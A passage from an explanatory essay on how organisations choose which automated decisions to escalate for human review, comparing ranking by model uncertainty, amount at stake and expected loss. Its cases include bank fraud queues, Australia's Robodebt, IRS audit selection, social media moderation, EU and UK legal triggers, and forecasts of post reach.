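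Some evidence suggests the opposite. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people each sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth, without telling them whether they were right. People who saw 90% smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% for people who saw equal numbers of each, perhaps because the first group doubted that so many in a row could be smooth. An analyst who reacted this way to a long run of genuine payments would begin to block some of them.

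Feedback may explain part of the conflict. Caruso and colleagues found that people leaned more towards "nothing here" in experiments where they were told after every trial whether they had been right. They also cite classification tasks without feedback in which people leaned the other way. A bank analyst often learns within minutes that a customer did intend a payment, but may never hear about a missed fraud. It is hard to predict which way this uneven feedback would push the analyst.

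Missed errors alone would not make uncertainty the better trigger in the invented queue. If analysts missed 40% of the errors among the large payments, which is near the top of the usual range in the experiments Caruso and colleagues cite, ranking by amount would still save 58,500 euros. The uncertainty queue saves 5,000 euros even if analysts catch every error in it. Analysts would have to miss about 95% of the errors in the amount queue for the two queues to save the same amount.

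Wrongly blocked payments are a bigger danger. If analysts block 1% of the 495 genuine large payments and each block does 20,000 euros of harm, as in the earlier house deposit example, the blocks cost about 99,000 euros. That is more than the queue saves even if the analysts catch every fraudulent payment. So if a long run of genuine payments makes analysts suspicious, as the galaxy images may have done, escalating by amount could leave the bank and its customers worse off than they would be with no review.

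### When the two signals agree

The choice between the signals matters little when the largest cases are also the most doubtful. If the large payments in the invented queue had the 20% error probability and all the small ones had 0.5%, all three rankings would put the same payments first. This may roughly hold where large cases are unusual and the model is less confident about unusual cases. A bank can check by ranking a month of past payments by size and by uncertainty, then counting how many appear in the top 500 of both rankings.

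The choice between signals also matters little when either stakes or uncertainty hardly varies across cases. If every error does about the same harm, ranking by uncertainty is the same as ranking by expected loss, as in Chow's rule. If the model is about equally reliable on every case, ranking by the amount at stake is enough.

Lykouris and Weng give a similar condition for online posts. In their model, the software's only information about a post is its type. Harm varies among posts of the same type, and its average is negative if the type is mostly benign. The software keeps a post if the average for its type is negative and removes it otherwise. If harm is normally distributed with the same spread for every type, reviewers do the most good on borderline posts, those whose type has an average close to zero.

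When the spread of harm differs between types of case, the type the software gets wrong most often may not be the one where review prevents the most loss. Suppose one type has an average harm of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. The software decides correctly in half of the first type and about 69% of the second. Reviewing a case of the second type still prevents about five times as much loss on average, because the errors there are much larger.

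### One fault repeated thousands of times

All three rankings score each case separately, which is the most serious objection to case-level stakes. Suppose an update makes the bank's model release 100 fraudulent 50-euro payments of the same kind every day, each with 99.5% confidence. Each payment has an apparent expected loss of 25 cents and ranks at the bottom under expected loss and ties for the bottom under the other two. Over a year these payments cost 1.8 million euros, as much as 91 frauds of 20,000 euros.

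The usual calculation undervalues a review when errors share a cause. If an analyst catches a 50-euro error in one payment and the bank then repairs the model, the review saves the 50 euros and everything the fault would have cost afterwards. The stakes of that single payment don't include the later losses, which may be thousands of times larger.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a public example. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover welfare overpayments dating back to 2010–11, and it relied heavily on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Averaging spreads a person's income evenly over a period. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year, including those when they claimed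 benefits. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, whose preface appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

The Australian Senate's Community Affairs References Committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* (2022) that the Robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government referred to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The committee's figures give an average debt of about 4,000 dollars. Some debts were tiny, since the debt collectors' task was to recover debts of 20 dollars or more, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

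An uncertainty trigger would probably have missed the fault in income averaging. Averaging is a fixed calculation that gives a definite answer for everyone, so it produces no low confidence score to trigger escalation. Because averaging goes wrong when income is uneven, a designer could have used irregular earnings as a signal. But a designer who understood that would already have known the method was unsound.

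A stakes trigger would have sent some debts to a person, though probably a minority. The debts averaged 4,000 dollars, so at most a fifth can have reached 20,000. An official told to check the arithmetic on one of those would have found it correct. Only an official with the authority to reject the averaging method could have caught the error.

The scheme did have a rough way to treat people differently based on how badly a mistake might hurt them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes "vulnerability indicators" that should have excluded some recipients from the scheme or brought them more help. Officials applied them inconsistently, and the indicators often lapsed from people's files. Even if the indicators had worked, they would have spared those people but left the method in place for everyone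 else.

Case-by-case review did find the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, yet the scheme ran from 2015–16 to 2019. The published summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that it was also under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 it decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The tribunal cases show that a reviewer can overturn one decision after another while the system keeps making the same mistake. We can't infer from them how soon a routing rule would have revealed the fault, because the tribunal heard only people who had chosen to appeal.

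Robodebt left years to act, but a fault can also do its damage within an hour. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, discuss the trading firm Knight Capital, whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They split expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of that harm. The second factor depends on how quickly people can detect a failure and switch the system off. Analysts reviewing trades one at a time could hardly have kept up. To stop a fault like this, somebody has to watch the running total and have the authority to halt the whole system. Random checks of small decisions can help find slower faults.

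## Whose loss counts as the stakes?

The calculations so far have added up losses in euros, mostly without distinguishing who bears them. Suppose the bank's model releases two fraudulent payments of 20,000 euros each. In the first case, a thief broke into the account, and the law requires the bank to refund the customer. In the second, a fraudster tricked the customer into sending the money, and the law leaves the loss with the customer. The model made the same mistake both times, but a bank that counts only its own losses puts the stakes at 20,000 euros in the first case and near zero in the second, so it would never review payments of the second kind. If a new law required refunds for both, those payments would move up the review queue, although the fraud would do no more damage than before.

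Blocked payments raise the same problem. In the earlier example, reviewing the house deposit came out as doing more harm than good because the bank counted what the customer would lose if the sale fell through. If the bank counts only the customer's annoyance, which Elkan assumed to be about 20, the review is worth about 75 euros.

A bank has some reason to count only its own losses, because they appear in its accounts, while it has to guess how much a delay harms a customer. But competition puts little pressure on the bank to weigh customers' losses properly, since customers can't see the escalation rule and most learn how it affects them only after something has gone wrong. This weakens another argument the bank might make, that customers who dislike its caution can go elsewhere.

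### Weighing a loss against income

Suppose the model is about to release two payments, each with a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and the analyst has time to check only one. The customers would bear any loss. A household that loses 200 euros may miss its rent, while a richer one may hardly notice.

| | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 1,000 euros | 10,000 euros |
| Payment | 200 euros | 1,000 euros |
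| Expected loss | 20 euros | 100 euros |
| Expected loss as a share of monthly income | 2% | 1% |

Household B ranks first by amount, but household A ranks first by share of income. Economists justify ranking by share with the declining marginal utility of income: an extra euro matters less to someone with a higher income. A common way to account for this is to divide the loss by income raised to some power. A power of 0 gives the ranking by amount, and a power of 1 gives the ranking by share of income. B's payment is five times A's and B's income is ten times A's, so the ranking switches at a power of about 0.7, where ten raised to that power equals five. A bank that chose 0.6 would check B's payment, and one that chose 0.8 would check A's.

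Research on how people spend and save provides some evidence of how quickly the value of an extra euro declines as people get richer, but it can't settle whether the bank should favour one customer over another on those grounds. A customer may reasonably expect the bank to protect every euro equally. The bank also sees only income paid into its own accounts, so a rich customer whose salary goes elsewhere may look poor.

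Weighting by income also sends more of poor households' payments to review. This helps them when the review stops a fraud and hurts them when it delays their rent. The burden of review is much heavier in tax enforcement, where the person under review has to produce the evidence.

### What US tax audits show

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepts most tax returns as filed and audits a few. Choosing which returns to audit resembles escalation. The default decision is to accept a return, which is wrong if the return understates the tax owed. The stakes for the government are the missing tax.

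Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. They used 71,900 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, which measure misreporting among taxpayers in general rather than only those who looked suspicious. They trained models on three quarters of the data, tested them on the rest, and scaled the results up to the whole population. Some models ranked returns by the probability of an understatement above $200. Others ranked them by the expected amount of the understatement, which is in effect ranking by expected loss because it combines probability and size.

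The table gives results for random forests, which average many decision trees. In the upper rows, each model selected the same number of returns, about 1.1 million or 0.644% of taxpayers. In the lower rows, each model had the same budget, $125 million.

| | Ranked by probability | Ranked by expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Same number of audits** | | |
| Missing tax found | $3.05 billion | $10.22 billion |
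| Audits that found no significant misreport | 3.5% | 23.3% |
| Cost to the IRS | $80 million | $500 million |
| **Same budget** | | |
| Missing tax found | $3.7 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Missing tax found if ranked per dollar of audit cost | $19.0 billion | $21.1 billion |

With the number of audits fixed, ranking people by expected amount found more than three times as much tax as ranking them by probability. The probability model selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top fifth. The expected-amount model selected mostly people with high incomes, much as a model with perfect knowledge would have done. High earners misreport more often and by larger amounts, but Black and colleagues suggest that their misreporting is harder to predict, so a model that selects near-certain errors misses them. However, almost a quarter of the expected-amount model's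 audits burdened people who had done nothing significantly wrong.

With the budget fixed, the advantage disappeared, because an audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. Ranking returns by expected amount per dollar of audit cost then found the most tax, but almost all the audits fell on people with low incomes. This is essentially the earlier rule of ranking cases by the value of review per minute. It maximises what the IRS recovers for its money, partly by ignoring the burden audits place on the taxpayer.

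Low-income audits may not be such good value once all costs are included. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimated that an extra dollar spent on audits yields more than $12 from taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes and $5 from those below the median. They took costs from comprehensive internal accounts, while Black and colleagues counted only the examiners' time. The two studies also measured the returns from audits differently, so the difference in costs may explain only part of the conflict.

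### Which dollars the IRS counted

Ranking by dollars still requires choosing which dollars to count. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mostly from tax year 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from people's names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers that the government pays through the tax system.

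To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate different ways of selecting EITC claimants. Each simulated model selected 1.45% of them, the share the IRS audited in practice. One model ranked returns by the amount of tax credits the claimant had probably overclaimed, and another by the total tax the claimant had probably failed to report.

| | Ranked by overclaimed credits | Ranked by total underreporting |
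|---|---|---|
| Audit rate, Black claimants | 2.84% | 0.45% |
| Audit rate, other claimants | 1.09% | 1.71% |
| Underreporting found | $2.30 billion | $4.11 billion |
| Cost to the IRS | $13 million | $134 million |

Both models ranked returns by predicted dollars, but each would audit a different group more often. The model that predicted overclaimed credits came close to the real audit rates, which were about 3.0% for Black claimants and 1.0% for others. Overclaims often involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, and such errors were more common among Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues think lower marriage rates contribute, because the rules can prevent an unmarried partner from claiming a child they help to support. The largest total underreporting came from a disproportionately non-Black group of people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for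 the credit.

A dollar of overclaimed credit and a dollar of hidden income cost the government the same. The US budget office treats these credits as high-priority programmes for preventing improper payments, which is a reason to pursue overclaims. But Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress doesn't require the IRS to put overclaims ahead of other underreporting. They also tested whether ranking by probability instead of dollars would narrow the racial gap. It did for overclaimed credits, but ranking total underreporting by probability selected relatively more Black claimants than ranking it by dollars. So moving from probability to expected loss has no dependable effect on racial disparity, and the kind of loss the IRS chose to pursue mattered most here.

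The taxpayer's costs are also large. Using earlier estimates, Elzayn and colleagues report that an audit by mail takes the taxpayer about 30 hours and costs about $643, counting both expenses and the value of that time. The IRS spends about $23 auditing an EITC return without substantial business income and about $370 auditing one with it. Suppose the first audit is by mail and the second is in an IRS office, where the taxpayer's cost averages $1,717. The second audit is then sixteen times as expensive for the IRS, but only about three times as expensive for the IRS and the taxpayer together. This ratio is rough because the averages come from different groups of taxpayers, but counting both sides' costs would clearly shrink the cost advantage of low-income audits.

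### Harms without a common scale

Losses from tax and payment errors can at least be compared in money. When a platform wrongly removes a post, it silences the author, and when it wrongly leaves up an abusive post, it exposes someone to abuse. These harms fall on different people and neither has a price, but the platform must still choose which decisions its reviewers will look at.

Suppose the software removes one post with a 10% chance that the removal is wrong, and leaves up another with a 5% chance that it is abusive. If cases are ranked by probability times harm, the removal should be reviewed first as long as leaving abuse online is less than twice as bad as a wrongful removal. Someone who thinks the two harms are equal and someone who thinks the abuse is one and a half times as bad would therefore review the same case first. A platform can try a range of ratios to find the cases whose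 order changes, since people need to agree on the exact ratio only for those cases.

A platform could also keep two queues, one for removals and one for posts left up, and give each a fixed share of the reviewers' time. This guarantees some attention to both harms, which helps if the platform would otherwise have chosen a bad ratio between them, but the split still implies a ratio. Suppose the cases within each queue are about equally severe, and reviewers start with the most doubtful. If the last removal they review has a 2% chance of being wrong and the last left-up post they review has a 10% chance of being abusive, the platform is treating a wrongful removal as five times as bad as missed abuse. Extra review for prominent accounts adds another weight, in favour of people who already have an audience.

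Some people would reject any such ratio because they regard free expression as a right that no amount of prevented harm can outweigh. A platform could respect that view by requiring a person to approve every removal of political speech. Reviewers would then have less time to help the targets of abuse, so the rule would favour the speakers.

### Why an irreversible decision costs more

An irreversible decision makes an error impossible to repair and takes away the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value."

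Suppose a bank's model recommends permanently closing a shopkeeper's account on suspicion of money laundering. The suspicion has a 60% chance of being right, in which case closure prevents 10,000 euros of harm. If the suspicion is wrong, closure costs the shopkeeper 12,000 euros. Closing the account now prevents an expected 6,000 euros of harm and causes an expected 4,800, a net gain of 1,200 euros. If the only alternative is to leave the account open for good, the bank should close it.

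But suppose the bank can ask for the shop's invoices, which will settle the question within a week, and a guilty shopkeeper would do 1,000 euros of harm in that time. Waiting for the invoices then prevents an expected 5,400 euros of harm, 60% of the remaining 9,000, without harming an innocent shopkeeper. That is 4,200 euros better than closing the account now. A stakes score based only on the 12,000-euro loss would leave out this benefit, because it depends on what the bank could learn by waiting.

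If the bank could lift the freeze after a week, at a cost of only 500 euros to an innocent shopkeeper, freezing the account at once would be better, with an expected net gain of 5,800 euros. Waiting is also pointless if the invoices won't show whether the shopkeeper is innocent, since the week would add an expected 600 euros of harm. The case for holding an irreversible decision, including an AI agent's irreversible action, therefore depends on whether the reviewer can find out something the system didn't know.

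A decision that an institution can reverse can still do permanent harm to the person it affects. The IRS often freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit and pays it later if the return was correct. But Black and colleagues note that families may need the refund for rent, car repairs or health care. If a family is evicted while waiting, paying the refund months later won't undo the eviction.

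### Legal triggers

Several laws require human involvement based on a decision's effects or a system's use, regardless of the model's confidence.

| Rule | What triggers human involvement | What the trigger attaches to | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | The individual decision | Since May 2018 |
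| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A decision with the same kinds of effect, usually when the person asks for human intervention | The individual decision | Fully since 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making | A significant decision about matters such as lending, housing, employment or health care | The individual decision, by type | From January 2027 for businesses already using such systems |
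| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | One of the two highest impact levels | The whole system | To systems developed or bought since April 2020 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A use that the Act classes as high-risk | The whole system | From December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for systems in regulated products |

GDPR Article 22 allows such decisions only where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. According to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice has held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

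In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that produces scores for lenders. SCHUFA didn't refuse anyone a loan itself, but the court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, attributes this ruling to a factual finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. A decision therefore still falls under Article 22 if an employee makes it but nearly always follows the score, however accurate the score is.

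The UK has since moved from what Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps tighter restrictions for sensitive data such as health records. For most other significant decisions, an organisation may automate the decision if it tells people about it and lets them challenge it, make their case and obtain human intervention. So the person affected is usually the one who escalates the case.

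That arrangement may fail the people with the most to lose. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) that children, people with certain disabilities and people in precarious finances may be less able to challenge a decision and more likely to suffer from a wrong one. It also says that the same processing, such as targeted advertising, can have a significant effect on a child but not on an adult. A company therefore can't always tell from the type of decision alone whether its effect is significant.

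The UK law also limits whose losses count. The test is generally the effect on the person whose data the system processed, and in law enforcement only adverse effects on that person count. If software wrongly clears a dangerous suspect, the suspect isn't adversely affected, so the decision doesn't trigger the safeguards, even if a victim is badly harmed as a result.

California's rules list the areas of life in which a decision counts as significant. A business that relies on automation for such a decision must generally let people opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it. A list is easier to apply than a test of effects, but it puts a small loan and a mortgage in the same category.

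The AI Act, like Canada's directive with its impact levels, sets its trigger for a whole system. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand and override its output and stop the system, but it mostly doesn't specify which cases they should review. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, though, two people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

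All five triggers work by category, so a bank can't use them to decide whose case to read first if 3,000 people ask for human intervention in the same week.

### Is a crude measure easier to check?

A bank could object that adjusting for income, distress and lost options makes a stakes measure worse, because few outsiders will understand the result. If the bank ranks payments by amount instead, it can publish the rule in one sentence, and an auditor with the payment records can check that it was followed. In the two-household example, changing one setting from 0.6 to 0.8 reverses the order, and a customer would be unlikely to discover the change. The ICO similarly lists criteria that an organisation can audit and improve among the benefits of automated decisions.

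The objection holds for hidden settings, but a crude measure can also hide value judgements. Public documents said the main EITC audit programme aimed to find people who didn't qualify for the credits they claimed, but only researchers with access to confidential tax records could show how that aim affected Black claimants.

The IRS's measure of a successful audit has a similar flaw. If a taxpayer doesn't answer a letter, the IRS generally disallows the claim, so the audit appears to have found an error. One study that Black and colleagues cite found that up to 75% of EITC audits by mail went against the taxpayer because of a missing reply, undeliverable mail or an insufficient response. GAO, the congressional watchdog, warned that using past results to plan new audits may lead the IRS to select people who are unlikely to reply rather than people who owe tax. IRS officials told GAO that Black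 taxpayers are less likely to respond.

A measure can include value judgements and still be auditable if the organisation publishes them. A bank could announce that it counts losses double for customers below a stated income, which is nearly as easy to check as the amount alone. The bank should also report whose cases it reviews and what happens to them, because that can't be learned from the formula. After acknowledging the racial disparity, the IRS reduced its audits of EITC claimants and began testing two new selection models. Its inspector general, TIGTA (2025), found that the IRS had not yet set goals for measuring success, so there was no agreed standard for judging the new models.

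Publishing a rule makes it easier to evade. The IRS keeps the details of its selection process secret so that taxpayers can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit. Similarly, a fraudster who knows that a bank reviews every payment above 10,000 euros will send 9,900. The bank could publish what it counts as a loss and how it weighs different customers, but show the exact thresholds only to an outside auditor. It could also check a random sample of the payments below those thresholds.

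## Can the stakes be predicted before the outcome is known?

However an organisation defines harm, it has to estimate the possible harm in each case before it knows the outcome. For a payment, the largest possible loss is the amount. Most other decisions require a stakes forecast, which is a prediction of how much harm an error would do, before the system decides whether to escalate.

| Decision | Known when the system decides | Has to be forecast |
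|---|---|---|
| Release a payment | The amount | How much the bank could recover |
| Leave a post up | Views so far | Views still to come |
| Let a patient wait | Symptoms, pulse, blood pressure | How the patient's condition will change |
| Approve a credit line | The limit and the current balance | The balance if the borrower defaults |
| Settle an injury claim | The bills so far | The final cost |

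The stakes of a Facebook post are especially hard to predict. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe a simulator of Facebook's review queues in *QUEST* and point out that nobody knows how severe a post is until a reviewer has looked at it. The forecast of how many views the post will get also changes while it waits, so its place in the queue has to change too.

### A few posts get most of the views

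Suppose 999 posts get 100 views each and one gets a million. The median is 100 views, the average is about 1,100, and the largest post accounts for 91% of all views. A model that predicts 100 views for every post is right for 99.9% of them but useless for deciding which ones to review.

Real data are nearly as lopsided. In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) counted the posts and comments in 9,780 discussions on a Reddit forum about the future, excluding those that ended within half an hour. The median was 14 and the average was 124.8. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025) measures how far news stories spread. The median for real stories was 19.5, and the top 5% were above 59,315. Even if those top stories had only just reached that threshold, they alone would bring the average to nearly 3,000, about 150 times the median.

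The average is also hard to estimate. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) found that reshare counts for the most widely reshared photos on Facebook roughly follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. The fitted exponent was 2.1 for photos from pages, which are the accounts of companies and celebrities, and 2.2 for photos from ordinary users. With an exponent of 2.1, photos with more than a given number of reshares average 11 times that number. With 2.2, they average only 6 times that number, and with 2 the average is infinite. The average on a real platform is finite because the number of users is finite, but a small error in the exponent can still nearly double the estimate.

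### How views lead to more views

Many reach forecasts start from a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. *Experimental Evaluation of Baselines for Forecasting Social Media Timeseries* (2022) notes that the model originally described earthquakes. Its basic form is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *tᵢ*), summed over all earlier events *tᵢ*.

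For a post, λ(*t*) is the rate at which views arrive at time *t*, and μ is the rate at which they would arrive without the effect of earlier views. Each earlier view, at time *tᵢ*, adds an amount φ to the rate, and this amount fades over time. If somebody with many followers reshares the post, a burst of views follows, and some of those viewers reshare it too. The effect fades unless new reshares keep it going.

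A post's total views depend on how many further views each view directly triggers. If the average is 0.8, one view leads to a chain of five, counting itself. The chain grows to ten at 0.9 and twenty at 0.95. A small error in this average can therefore double the forecast when a post is close to sustaining its own growth.

*Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues, 2020) adapts the process for Facebook, where recomputing a forecast from a post's whole history would be too slow. It assumes that the effect of each view fades exponentially, so the expected number of future views is the current rate divided by a single number that describes how fast the growth is dying out. If a post gets 1,000 views an hour and that number is 0.1 per hour, it should get 10,000 more views, about 4,500 of them in the next six hours. A reviewer who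 opens it now can prevent up to 10,000 views, while one who opens it in six hours can prevent up to about 5,500. The stakes of leaving it unreviewed therefore depend on when a reviewer would otherwise reach it.

### How accurate are forecasts of reach?

Haimovich and colleagues tested their method on 100,000 public posts by Facebook pages, using 1,889 facts about each post, its page and the reactions so far. Half of the forecasts of total views were off by more than 56.5%. For a post that eventually got 10,000 views, a 56.5% error means a forecast of 4,350 or 15,650.

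A review queue mainly needs the posts in the right order. The forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.821 with the actual views, which means about 91% of pairs of posts were in the right order if the measure follows its usual definition. Ordering posts is easier when some get a thousand times as many views as others. The test also covered only pages, and Cheng and colleagues found photos from pages easier to predict than photos from ordinary users.

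For their own, simpler test, they took 150,572 photos that people had reshared at least five times and predicted whether each would reach ten reshares, which about half did. The model was right 79.5% of the time. It was right 78.0% of the time using only the timing of the early views and reshares, and 55.8% using only the photo's content, which is little better than chance. Accuracy rose as the model saw more of a photo's history. But doubling from five reshares to ten doesn't make a photo dangerous, and a platform needs to know which photos will reach a million people.

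Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) were more pessimistic in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. Using 852 million tweets from February 2015, they tried to predict, before anyone had retweeted a link, how many retweets it would get. Their best model explained 42% of the variation, or 48% for tweets with complete information. The tweet's content explained less than 5%, and the author's past average number of retweets predicted almost as well as all the information combined. They argue that much of the remaining variation is luck, because early chance differences grow as a post spreads. They can't rule out that better data would help, but in their simulations, even slight uncertainty about a post's appeal sharply limited how well any model could predict its spread.

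The two studies are compatible because Cheng and colleagues watched the photo start to spread and Martin and colleagues did not. Martin and colleagues call the first approach "peeking" and object that it doesn't tell anyone how to make a successful post. This matters little to a platform that wants to stop harmful posts. Peeking is a problem for such a platform mainly because some people see a harmful post before the platform can predict its spread. In the data Sahu and colleagues collected from the social network Bluesky, 8.7% of a discussion's eventual posts appeared within two minutes, and 22.7% within twenty.

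Newer work mostly confirms that timing and the pattern of sharing are more informative than content. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) found this for memes, and Sahu and colleagues report that large language models are limited as predictors of popularity. *From Veracity to Diffusion* measured how well early engagement separates the most widely shared 5% of stories from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between the first tweet and the tenth, the score rose from 0.685 to 0.907 for real news but fell from 0.661 to 0.537 for fake news. These figures come from one small part of one study, but they suggest that a forecast can work well overall and still fail on the posts a moderator most wants to catch.

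### When waiting beats reviewing at once

If a forecast improves while a post is waiting, delaying the review may be better even when the post looks dangerous. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues show this in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), using three kinds of post described by the harm each does per period if nobody reviews it.

| Post | First period | Each of the next four periods | Total |
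|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| BlueVideo | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| RedVideo | 3 | 6 | 27 |

In each period, one text post and one video arrive, and the platform can review one post. A new video is equally likely to be blue or red, and nobody can tell which until the next period.

Both standard rules select the new video for review. One ranks posts by current harm, which is 3 for the video and 2 for the text. The other ranks them by expected remaining harm, which is 15 for the video (the average of 3 and 27) and 10 for the text. Either way, no text post is ever reviewed, and the platform suffers harm of 10 per period.

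If the platform leaves each new video up for one period, the video causes a harm of 3, but its colour becomes known. The reviewer then takes the previous video if it turned out red, which happens in half of the periods, and otherwise takes the new text post. The unreviewed text posts cause an average harm of 5 per period, so the total harm falls from 10 to 8. It falls because the reviewer never reviews a blue video that was about to become harmless.

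Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a score for each waiting post. The score adds the harm expected in the coming period to the harm expected later, assuming the platform can stop the harm at any later time with a review counted at the capacity price. In the example, the capacity price is 10 because one more review would go to a new text post, which scores 10. A new video scores 8, which is 3 for the coming period plus 5 for the even chance that it will need a review later. A video that has turned red scores 16. If a new video does more than 5 units of harm in its first period, its score exceeds the text post's and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

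When posts outnumber reviews, this rule is provably close to optimal on a large platform. Its shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the platform's size, so when the platform quadruples in size, the shortfall about doubles while the total harm quadruples.

The exact score is hard to compute for billions of posts, so Gocmen and colleagues also propose an approximation. It multiplies the probability that a post breaks the rules by the sum of its views in the last period and a forecast of its remaining views. The forecast counts any total above a cap as equal to the cap. Without a cap, a tiny chance of enormous popularity can push a post to the top of the queue, even though the platform could review it later if it took off.

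The approximation was tested on the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos, whose totals ranged from 18 to 509 million and were capped at about 9.9 million. The simulated reviewers could handle 1% to 20% of the videos. Capping cut the typical forecasting error on new videos from about 1.87 million views to 0.42 million, partly because it limits how large an error can be. Compared with the two standard rules, the new rule reduced views of violating videos by at least 3.6%. It needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to prevent the same number of violating views.

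The view counts were real, but Gocmen and colleagues drew each video's violation probability at random between 0 and 1, without regard to its views. If violating videos spread differently from others, as the fake news stories did, the gain could be larger or smaller. The simulation treats all reviews as equally long, so the saving in hours is a saving in the number of reviews. It also assumes that reviewers always recognise a violation. The advantage persisted when the researchers made the probabilities badly calibrated, but it was weaker on synthetic data resembling online advertisements. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, which sponsored the research.

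The rule did much better when it used each video's true future views instead of forecasts, so forecast accuracy still matters. Better forecasts could not eliminate the whole gap, because a video's popularity depends partly on chance.

Waiting helps only if a platform learns something and can still act on it. A fraudulent payment does nearly all of its harm when a bank releases it, so watching it for another hour would do little good.

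### When the forecast is wrong

If a platform underestimates every post's views by half, the order of the review queue stays the same, although a fixed threshold would escalate too few posts. Errors that differ between posts can put the queue in the wrong order. Suppose two posts each have a 10% chance of breaking the rules. The platform expects 50,000 views for the first and 5,000 for the second, and the reviewer has time for only one. If the forecasts are the wrong way round, the reviewer prevents an expected 500 violating views and misses the chance to prevent 5,000. Expected loss is the error probability multiplied by the stakes, so a tenfold mistake in either distorts the queue equally.

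A forecast can also accurately predict the wrong measure of harm, such as views. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. According to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), people viewed the video fewer than 200 times during the broadcast and about 4,000 times before the company removed it. A review queue ordered by views would have placed it far below thousands of harmless clips.

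Facebook's queue took more than views into account. The NZ Herald reported that the company gave user reports about live videos what it called "accelerated review", because there is a better chance of getting help to the scene while a video is live. But the first user report of this video came 29 minutes after it began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook said it might have removed the video faster if someone had flagged it while it was live, and promised to re-examine how it handles live and recently live videos.

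Whether a video is live is a sensible signal of whether emergency services can still save someone, but it does little to predict the harm a recording can do afterwards, which begins to build up only once people copy and share it. Facebook eventually got the important information from New Zealand's police, who told Good Morning America that they received the first emergency call at 1:41 p.m. and contacted Facebook at 2:29 p.m. Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from them, as its vice president Guy Rosen wrote in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*.

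Rosen rejected delaying all live video the way television broadcasters sometimes do. He argued that a delay would not help because there were millions of live broadcasts a day. A delay helps only if someone is watching, and the company would still have needed a way to choose which broadcasts to watch.

### Forecasting urgency in an emergency department

In an emergency department, a nurse usually triages arriving patients, sorting them by how soon each needs a doctor. The stakes are what would happen to the patient during the wait. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. The table shows an invented day with 1,000 patients.

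| | Nurse rates as urgent | Nurse rates as not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly urgent** | 40 | 10 |
| **Not urgent** | 110 | 840 |

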